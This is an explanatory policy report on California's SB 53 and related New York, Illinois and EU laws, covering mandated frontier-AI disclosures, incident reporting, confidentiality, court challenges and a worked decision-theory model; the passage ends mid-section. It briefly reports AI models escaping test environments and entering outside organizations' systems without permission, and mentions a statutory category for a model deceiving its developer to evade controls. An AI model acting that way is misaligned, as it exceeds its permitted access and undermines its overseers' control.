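# Mandated AI Disclosures as Evidence for Later Rules and Legislation

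## How disclosure by AI developers is meant to inform later law

Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a company to publish or send to a government body. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required it since January 1, 2026 from the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Those companies must publish a description of how they manage the risk of catastrophe and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

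SB 53 is a disclosure-first statute, meaning that it requires companies to report what they do before any substantive rules govern their conduct. A substantive rule requires, limits or forbids the conduct itself, for example by ordering every developer to pass an outside safety test before it releases a model. Supporters of disclosure-first statutes argue, among other reasons, that lawmakers with a few years of reports to draw on will write better substantive rules than they could today. This claim depends on whether substantive rules follow disclosure at all and, if they do, whether the disclosed information improves them. Evidence of the first does not establish the second, because a legislature can pass a strict law the year after a disclosure law without using the disclosures.

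### Frontier models and what SB 53 asks for

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is an AI model trained on a very broad body of data that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and in practice they are usually the ones that took the most computation to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators. The statute defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

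The developer of a frontier model knows things about it that outsiders cannot easily find out. Its staff chose the training data, ran the tests before release and use the model inside the company. Everyone else depends largely on what the company publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about measures against those risks, and 15% for information about the effects of models in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still found that developers often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

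Disclosure is also limited to what someone has measured. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand a technology this new, and they want outside researchers to test it as well.

SB 53 requires four kinds of document, according to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as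 a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also regularly send Cal OES summaries, which stay confidential, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

The framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity, but the company chooses its own methods and danger thresholds. SB 53 does impose one substantive requirement here. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that a company must follow the methods it sets out, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less than they do, so lawmakers reading the frameworks may learn what companies are willing to be held to, which could fall well short of their actual practice.

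### The evidence dilemma

California first tried substantive rules with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened a working group to help supply that analysis.

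People in the field call this predicament the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that AI changes so fast that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond too early, but may leave society open to serious risks if they delay.

The phrase comes from an international assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts worried that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The Carnegie version adds that such measures may be hard to undo. This addition matters because the risk of a bad rule is a poor reason to wait if a legislature can repeal the rule the next year. But early choices also last when nobody regulates. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers built it for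 a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, got into 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained long afterwards because the basic design was already fixed. The persistence of early decisions is therefore a reason both to be cautious about early rules and to make some.

Disclosure is supposed to offer a way through. The argument goes roughly as follows:

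1. A duty to report needs less justification than a duty to change conduct. It costs less, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and it does not commit the state to any particular safety method.
2. The reports build up evidence about the risks and about what developers do to reduce them.
3. Lawmakers use that evidence to write substantive rules that they could not have written well at the start.

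Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law that generates evidence for later policies, and they explicitly say that further policy should follow it.

Any of these steps can fail. The reports may leave out what lawmakers need, and lawmakers may ignore them or act for other reasons. A legislature that collects reports for three years before acting also delays substantive rules by three years. If capabilities jump during that time, harm could occur before lawmakers have the evidence. Disclosure therefore eases the dilemma only where the reports arrive before the dangers they describe.

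### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from Newsom's working group, which published the California Report in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to work out how to manage their models' risks and to publish what they find. There are three checks on these claims. Outside evaluators test the models, employees can report wrongdoing with legal protection, and a reporting system covers incidents after release.

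Companies in the tobacco and oil industries have had important evidence and misled the public about it. In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed the harm. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not have the same motives, and some commenters on their draft thought AI companies were much more forthcoming.

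The tobacco case fits the argument less well than it first seems. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally did so in 1964. Yet the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, which is what the companies had lobbied for. The companies' internal files might have made such a weak rule harder to defend if someone had been able to force their release sooner. But regulators already knew about the link to cancer. What they lacked was at least partly political will, which a disclosure law does not directly supply.

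SB 53 also relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the statute supports this criticism. It forbids materially false statements and protects employees who report violations, but it gives no state official the power to inspect a developer or test a model. As a result, later lawmakers will have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of themselves.

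### What later lawmakers could learn

The word "evidence" covers several kinds of fact here, and a disclosure law may be good at producing one and useless for another.

One question for later law is which developers to cover. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in October 2025 fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions for this reason. Mandated disclosures are a poor way to find developers the law misses, because only companies it already covers have to report, and the information about DeepSeek came from a government test instead.

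Disclosures could also show which practices to require. SB 53 came about partly in this way. Leading developers had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presents SB 53 as turning those promises into law. If transparency reports show that nearly every large developer already brings in outside evaluators, a legislature could require all of them to do so with less concern that the requirement is impossible to meet.

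Disclosure is also meant to show how often harm occurs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organizations' systems without permission (Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*). Anthropic's cases came to light because the company looked for them, so a count of the incidents that companies happen to publish may be far too low. A duty to report is meant to produce a more consistent count.

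The last question is what compliance costs. While SB 53 was before the Assembly, its sponsors called the burden minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, predicted a heavy administrative load that would pull resources away from innovation. The California Legislature printed both views but had no data to choose between them. SB 53 does not require developers to report their compliance costs, so even after a year of filings, lawmakers would have to ask the companies, which have an obvious interest in giving a high figure.

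### Four tests of use

Disclosure laws can also serve other purposes, even if they never inform a rule. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature mentions public trust, accountability, competition between companies, and the state's ability to respond to an emerging threat. Bommasani and colleagues hope that publicity will embarrass careless developers into a "race to the top", and they add that governments need the information when they buy AI systems and enforce existing law. They also respond to the charge of "transparency washing", or pursuing disclosure for its own sake while nothing of substance changes, partly by arguing that a government should have a concrete plan for analyzing disclosures and basing decisions on them.

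Four tests help determine whether anyone actually based a decision on the disclosures. The tests apply both to legislation and to rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency adopts binding regulations under powers given by a legislature.

1. The mandated data existed before the rule. Companies had filed it by the time officials settled what the rule would require.
2. The people who wrote the rule cited the data, in a bill analysis, say, or in an agency's published reasons. This is weak evidence by itself, because an official can cite figures in support of a decision already made.
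3. The data changed the rule's content. A threshold, an exemption or a required practice came out differently because of it. This is the hardest test to apply, since it needs a comparison, ideally with an earlier draft.
4. The data supplied what other sources could not. If academic studies, voluntary reports or the government's own tests would have done as well, the mandate added little.

SB 53's own origins are a useful test case, although the disclosures were voluntary. Bommasani and colleagues relied on documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published alongside new models when they wrote that evidence of biological and other risks had grown. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener quoted that passage in announcing an expanded bill. So the information came first, and the bill's author cited it. It is much less clear that the information changed the bill's content, because SB 1047 had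 aimed at catastrophic harm a year earlier. The case does better on the fourth test, since few outsiders could have run the same evaluations on models before their release. But no law required the companies to publish those results, which raises the question of what a mandate adds. The legislature answered in the findings of the AGORA text that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough.

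## What the statutes collect, keep confidential and pass to lawmakers

SB 53 requires several kinds of disclosure, and some of them do not go to the Legislature. Companies publish some documents on their own websites. They send Cal OES incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public has no right to see either. Lawmakers are certain to receive only the yearly reports that state agencies write, starting in January 2027.

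### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must post its frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to the statute in AGORA. Over several years, the published versions should give lawmakers a dated history of where each company tightened or loosened its own rules and the reasons it gave.

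The transparency reports may be less useful. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line need to give only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers have to provide summaries, but an earlier version of the bill would have required much more from them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. They would have had to state how much time outside testers had with the model before release, what restrictions they placed on the testers, and why they decided to release any model that posed a catastrophic risk. The final law requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators took part. A legislature that wanted to require outside testing would need to know how long a useful test takes and which restrictions get in the way, but SB 53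 doesn't require anyone to report that information.

Companies may also redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. But SB 53 gives no official a right to ask for that version. A second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for September 11, notes that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request it. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably have to sue the company first and seek the document in court.

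### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the September analysis, the developer must still report to Cal OES afterwards. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

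A report must include the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the cause, the safeguard that failed or what the company changed afterwards, which are probably the facts that someone drafting a safety rule would most want. A company may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

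The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes most near misses. The July version of SB 53 counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it. The final law counts such access only if it results in death or injury, and it applies the same condition to a loss of control. It also counts harm from a full catastrophe. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the company would usually have nothing to report. Lawmakers trying to prevent a first disaster have little besides near misses to learn from, and SB 53 mostly leaves the disclosure of these events voluntary.

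The duty to report incidents is weaker still for smaller frontier developers. They face no fine under the act for failing to report one, because its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

But even a short mandatory report would be new for most of the industry. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, belongs to a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' openness. The news site CalMatters reported that only three of the 13 companies the group had recently studied regularly carried out incident reports.

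Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such an exemption, and its stated reason is that publishing the reports might endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. That is a good reason to keep a report secret while a weakness is open, but it is less convincing years after the company has fixed the weakness, and the exemption has no end date.

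Lawmakers may not see the original reports either. The codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows the state to share them with the Legislature but does not require it, although CalMatters wrote that the state will share them. Cal OES or the Attorney General "may" transmit a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

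### Internal use and reports from employees

Transparency reports cover only the models a company releases. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries about internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The September analysis calls these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

The summaries have no clear route to the Legislature. The clause that lets Cal OES pass reports to lawmakers covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries, and the agency's yearly report covers only incidents. Cal OES must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". None of this expressly forbids Cal OES to brief lawmakers, and a committee could ask it to, but a cautious agency could easily justify refusing. The July version of the bill would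 have required companies to publish these assessments. As the law stands, lawmakers are least likely to hear about unreleased models, which may well be the most capable ones in existence.

Under SB 53, only company management, employees and members of the public can send the state a report. The law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. That standard doesn't require harm to have happened, and it covers a frontier developer's smaller models, so an employee can report a near miss even when the company has no duty to.

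The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, which could matter because companies may hire outsiders to test their models. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, but what employees report there goes to the company's officers and directors each quarter, not to the state. Reports that reach the Attorney General are exempt from the Public Records Act.

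### What the yearly reports leave out

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both yearly reports must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

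Aggregation does little harm when thousands of hospitals or factories report, because the totals still show patterns. But SB 53 covers very few companies. Senator Wiener told a committee that the models above the threshold come from "a limited number of labs", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

If a yearly report gives only a total of six incidents, lawmakers can't tell whether six companies had one each or one company had all six. The first case would suggest a problem across the industry and perhaps a need for a new rule, while in the second it might be better to investigate that company. If the total was three the year before, lawmakers also can't tell whether models became more dangerous, another company crossed the threshold, or one company started looking harder for incidents.

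A more serious loss is that anonymized incidents can't be linked to the documents that companies publish. Suppose a legislator wants to know whether models that outside evaluators tested before release cause fewer incidents. The transparency reports should show which models had outside evaluators, but anonymization removes the name of the model involved in each incident. Such comparisons are the most plausible way for disclosures to change the content of a rule, which is the hardest of the four tests of use to meet.

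An agency also has reason to publish less when few companies file reports. If only two have filed, each can subtract its own incidents from the published total to learn how many the other had. A date or a description of the model might identify the company to anyone who follows the news. An agency trying to protect anonymity could therefore publish little more than a count.

Cal OES could recover some of the lost information by grouping incidents by cause, where it knows the cause, or by giving a legislative committee the original reports in confidence. But committees publish their bill analyses and could hardly cite a confidential report in one, so the reports might shape a bill without outsiders being able to tell.

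### The bargain of September 2025

Several of these gaps date from the last weeks before SB 53 passed. After the July hearing, the bill required annual outside audits from 2030 and set a revenue threshold of $100 million for large developers. It also let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. In early September Wiener amended the bill to drop the audits, remove the Attorney General's power and raise the threshold to $500 million. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

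The September analysis presents these changes as a response to opponents' concerns. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that they came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, which helps explain his administration's involvement. The committee approved the new version by 12 votes to 1, although the main business associations still opposed it unless it was amended further.

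The Attorney General's power covered only the definition of a large developer, so it could not have produced a safety standard. It did not extend to developers with fewer resources or to those well behind the frontier, but if such developers seemed likely to create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with it promptly. The final law has no equivalent duty. Instead, the California Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on three definitions, weighing criteria that include how easily outsiders can verify who is covered.

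Under the July version, the Attorney General's first regulation could have taken effect in January 2027. The Department's first recommendations are due by the same date, but the Legislature then has to pass a bill. If it did so in the autumn of 2027, the new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year later than the regulation could have. The Department also doesn't receive the confidential reports directly. Cal OES may share incident reports with it as an "appropriate" state agency, but no clause entitles the Department to see them.

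The audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols. According to the July analysis, the 2030 start date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

The amendments raised the revenue threshold, which exempts mid-sized developers from summarizing their risk assessments. But the final law also requires frontier developers with revenue below $100 million to publish basic facts about each model and report incidents. The July version would have required nothing from them.

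SB 53 also blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It gives no state agency the power to set safety standards, so any substantive rule that builds on the disclosures will almost certainly have to come from the Legislature.

### How information returns to the rule-maker elsewhere

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions but changed what happens to the information. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which adds the yearly independent audits that California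 dropped and New York doesn't have, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, differs in that the body that receives the reports can also change part of the law.

| Law | First full report to lawmakers | Changes the report must consider | What officials can change without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2027 | Three definitions | Which federal reporting standards count as equivalent |
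| New York, RAISE Act | January 2028 | Any part of the act | Implementing rules, including new reporting duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2029 | Any part of the act | Which federal standards count as equivalent |
| EU AI Act | August 2029, as adopted | Any part of the act | The computing threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models |

Of the three states, New York has the strongest feedback from disclosures to lawmaking. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, one office collects the reports, analyzes them and recommends changes to the law. It may share both internal-use summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and the act expressly keeps a report exempt from public disclosure after the office shares it. California's law only implies this exemption, which may make Cal OES more reluctant to share reports.

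New York's office can also fill gaps in the information it receives. For example, it may consider requiring details about what happened after an incident, or requiring companies to submit their frameworks. If the first year's incident reports contain too little detail to be useful, New York could require more by regulation, while California would need a new bill. But the office can only write rules to implement the act, which is about transparency, so requiring every developer to pass a safety test would almost certainly exceed its authority.

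Developers must report incidents to New York and Illinois sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. Faster reporting matters for an emergency response but makes little difference to a legislature that reads a summary a year later.

The Illinois audits are likely to matter more for legislation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check each year, starting in 2028, whether the company has complied with its framework and its publication duties. The auditor can read the unredacted documents. The company then publishes the audit report, with redactions, and sends a copy to the state. These reports would give lawmakers in any state their first independent account of whether companies' practices match their frameworks, but not of whether those practices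 are any good, because the audits cover only compliance with the act. Illinois also gives its emergency management agency no general power to write regulations, so the General Assembly would have to act on any problems the audits reveal.

In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can amend the computing threshold that brings a model under the strictest duties, currently 10^25 operations, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A scientific panel can alert regulators to risky models that the thresholds miss, according to the California Report, as quoted in the September analysis. The Commission can therefore use information about who should be covered to change the law's reach without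 new legislation, which is roughly the power that California's Attorney General lost. It cannot rewrite the main duties this way, and a full review of the act takes years.

### A federal channel that closed

The US government also briefly required AI developers to report on their models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to models above the same computing threshold that the states later adopted, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights and how their models performed in adversarial safety tests. The order was better for lawmakers than SB 53 in one respect, because it covered models that companies had only planned.

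In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, and the reports never informed a substantive rule. A reporting program has to last long enough for someone to use its results, and one based on an executive order can end the day a new president takes office. SB 53 is a statute, so ending it would require the state legislature to repeal it.

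### When an agency relies on confidential reports

If California gave an agency the power to set safety standards, the confidentiality that makes companies willing to report would become a problem, because agencies generally have to show the evidence behind their rules.

The leading federal case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used tests to set dust limits for new cement plants, but released the details of those tests only after issuing the rule, too late for manufacturers' criticism to affect it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the rule back, holding that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. Some judges doubt this doctrine. Brett Kavanaugh, then on the same court, wrote in 2008 that it has no basis in the text of the federal Administrative Procedure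 Act, but the court has kept applying it.

*Portland Cement* concerns federal agencies, but California's administrative procedure act similarly requires an agency to identify the studies and reports it relies on when it proposes a regulation. An agency that based a safety standard on confidential incident reports would have to publish a usable version of them, find public evidence for the same point, or risk losing in court. New York's office could face this problem first because it already has rulemaking power.

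None of this binds a legislature. Lawmakers can pass a bill after a confidential briefing, or with no evidence at all, and courts will not strike down the resulting law on the ground that lawmakers withheld their data. Confidential reports are therefore easier to use in legislation than in rulemaking. But outsiders cannot check them, and the cement manufacturers' objection that the tests might have been wrong applies equally to a statute.

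Trade secrets limit legislatures as well as agencies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged a federal pesticide law that let the EPA disclose the health and safety data the company had filed, and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation for destroying their value. The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed. The law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so disclosing trade secrets filed in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before or after that period.

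The case suggests that California could open future reports to the public with less legal risk than reports already on file. A company that files an incident report in 2026 does so under a statute that exempts the report from public records requests. If the Legislature later removed that exemption for existing reports, the company could argue that the state had broken a promise, although the exemption may be a weaker promise than the explicit guarantee Monsanto had. Reading the reports in confidence to draft a better law would keep the companies' secrets intact, so *Monsanto* gives them little ground to object.

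### Challenges to the duty to report

The First Amendment limits what a state legislature or agency can make companies disclose. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reporting requirements probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the requirements would probably fail. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

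A challenger could try the same argument against SB 53, since a company has to explain in its framework how it defines a dangerous capability, and people disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the safety of their own product, which looks more like ordinary product disclosure than like making a platform state what it counts as hate speech. Courts usually apply a more lenient test to required disclosures of factual information about a product.

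xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now testing where that line falls. It has sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In January 2026 the company argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and force it to share valuable data without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported.

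In early March, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also said the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political opinion.

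xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in effect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California argues that these are factual descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organization's brief on California's side, which argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

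The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so it won't settle the constitutional question. Still, if the court applied strict scrutiny even to a technical summary of training data, SB 53's publication requirements would be much easier to challenge. A narrow win for xAI on trade secrets would threaten SB 53 less, because SB 53 lets companies redact them.

Federal law could also displace the state statutes, and that would bind both legislatures and agencies. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 an executive order threatened to withhold broadband funding from states over their AI laws, Government Technology reported. But an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorized, and as of early December 2026 there was no sign that either was in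 force against SB 53's reporting duties.

A federal reporting law could stop incident reports from reaching California even without preempting SB 53. Cal OES may designate a federal standard as equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply by following the federal standard, even if it does not require them to report to California. New York's law allows the same designation but requires developers to send the state a copy of every incident report they file with federal authorities.

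## Theory: when information from regulated firms improves a rule

Even full and accurate reports can't improve a rule if lawmakers would pass the same one whatever the reports contained. Decision theorists call the improvement someone can expect from learning more before a decision the "value of information." In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), an article on why officials often learn too little before they decide, Stephenson defines it as the difference between the payoff an official expects after doing more research and the payoff she expects from deciding now.

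### A worked example

Imagine a legislature choosing between a light rule and a strict rule for some kind of AI model. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is high. If it passes the light rule and the risk is high, the harm costs 100. If it passes the strict rule and the risk is low, the needless burden costs 20. Choosing the right rule costs nothing. (The numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.)

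With no reports, the light rule has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the strict rule has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14. The legislature should pass the strict rule.

Under a reporting law, firms' reports reveal a high risk with probability d, and they never indicate a high risk when the risk is low. If the reports reveal a high risk, the legislature passes the strict rule and incurs no loss. If they don't, either the risk is low or the reports missed a high one.

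If the legislature responds to silence with the light rule, harm occurs only when the risk is high and the reports missed it, so the expected loss is 30 × (1 − d). If it responds with the strict rule, the expected loss is still 14, because a low risk always produces silence. The light rule is therefore better only if 30 × (1 − d) is less than 14, so d must exceed about 0.53.

| Chance that reports reveal a high risk (d) | Probability of high risk after silence | Best rule after silence | Expected cost |
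|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Strict | 14 |
| 0.5 | 18% | Strict | 14 |
| 0.6 | 15% | Light | 12 |
| 0.8 | 8% | Light | 6 |
| 1 | 0% | Light | 0 |

Reports that catch half of all high risks have no value in this example, because the legislature passes the strict rule whether or not a high risk is reported. When none is reported, the probability of high risk falls from 30% to 18%, but the light rule is better only below one in six, or about 17%. If reports catch 80% of high risks (d = 0.8), the absence of a report justifies the light rule, and the expected cost falls from 14 to 6.

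The greater the possible harm, the more reliably reports must reveal high risks before a lack of warnings can justify a light rule. If wrongly choosing a light rule did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, reports would have to reveal more than 95% of high risks. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a few years without alarming incident reports would be a weak argument for leaving developers alone.

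Even a poor reporting system can help by raising alarms. Suppose the legislature had initially put the chance of high risk at only 10%. Without reports, it would choose the light rule, which has an expected cost of 10, over the strict rule, which has an expected cost of 18. Any alarm would then lead it to switch to the strict rule, so reports that revealed only a fifth of high risks would cut the expected cost from 10 to 8. California resembles this case more closely, since it passed SB 53 without any general safety standard. Its reports could do a lot to show that a strict rule is needed, even if they could do little to rule out the need for one.

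Information is worth most when the decision is close. Stephenson gives the example of a pollution rule whose benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. An agency that puts the rule's cost at 40 would adopt it without further study. If the legislature adds procedural hurdles that cost the agency another 10, the agency is indifferent between adopting and rejecting the rule, and it has the strongest incentive to find out the true benefit. On these figures, knowing the exact benefit is worth 8 to the agency without the hurdles and 12.5 with them. If the hurdles cost 20, the value falls back to 8, because the agency would now reject the rule without further study.

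Officials may still not bother to learn what they should. Stephenson points out that an official who researches a question carefully puts in most of the time and effort, while the public gets nearly all the benefit. SB 53 makes companies produce the information at their own expense, but someone in Sacramento still has to read it, and legislators get little credit for doing so. Stephenson also concedes that on some questions new information won't change anyone's mind. If AI safety becomes a purely partisan issue, even perfect reports will have no value in the sense used here.

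### What it costs to wait

The example so far assumes that the reports arrive at once. Suppose instead that losses build up evenly over ten years and that useful reports take three years to accumulate. If the legislature keeps the light rule in the meantime, it can expect to lose 3 a year. After that, with d = 0.8, it can expect to lose 0.6 a year. The total is 13.2, made up of 9 during the wait and 4.2 over the remaining seven years. Passing the strict rule immediately and keeping it loses 14, so waiting for the reports is slightly better. If the reports took three and a half years, the total would be 14.4 and waiting would be worse.

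The legislature could do better than either option by passing the strict rule now, collecting reports anyway, and relaxing the rule after three years if there has been no alarm. That costs 4.2 for the first three years and 4.2 for the rest, or 8.4 in total. Stephenson makes the general point that acting doesn't rule out further research and often produces useful information itself.

This plan could fail in two ways. The legislature may be unable to relax the rule later, perhaps because companies that have already paid to comply want their competitors to pay too. The strict rule may also make it hard to learn whether it was needed. Three years without incidents could mean that the models were safe all along or that the rule kept dangerous ones off the market, and the legislature might not be able to tell which from the reports.

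A disclosure-first statute is easiest to defend when the light rule would be the better choice, given what lawmakers know, even without reports. Then the legislature isn't giving up a strict rule it should have passed, and the reports can only help. If lawmakers already believe the strict rule is the better choice, they need a further reason to hold off, such as the difficulty of repealing it.

### Why firms hold back

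The detection rate d depends on what companies choose to report, and that depends on what they think lawmakers will do with the reports.

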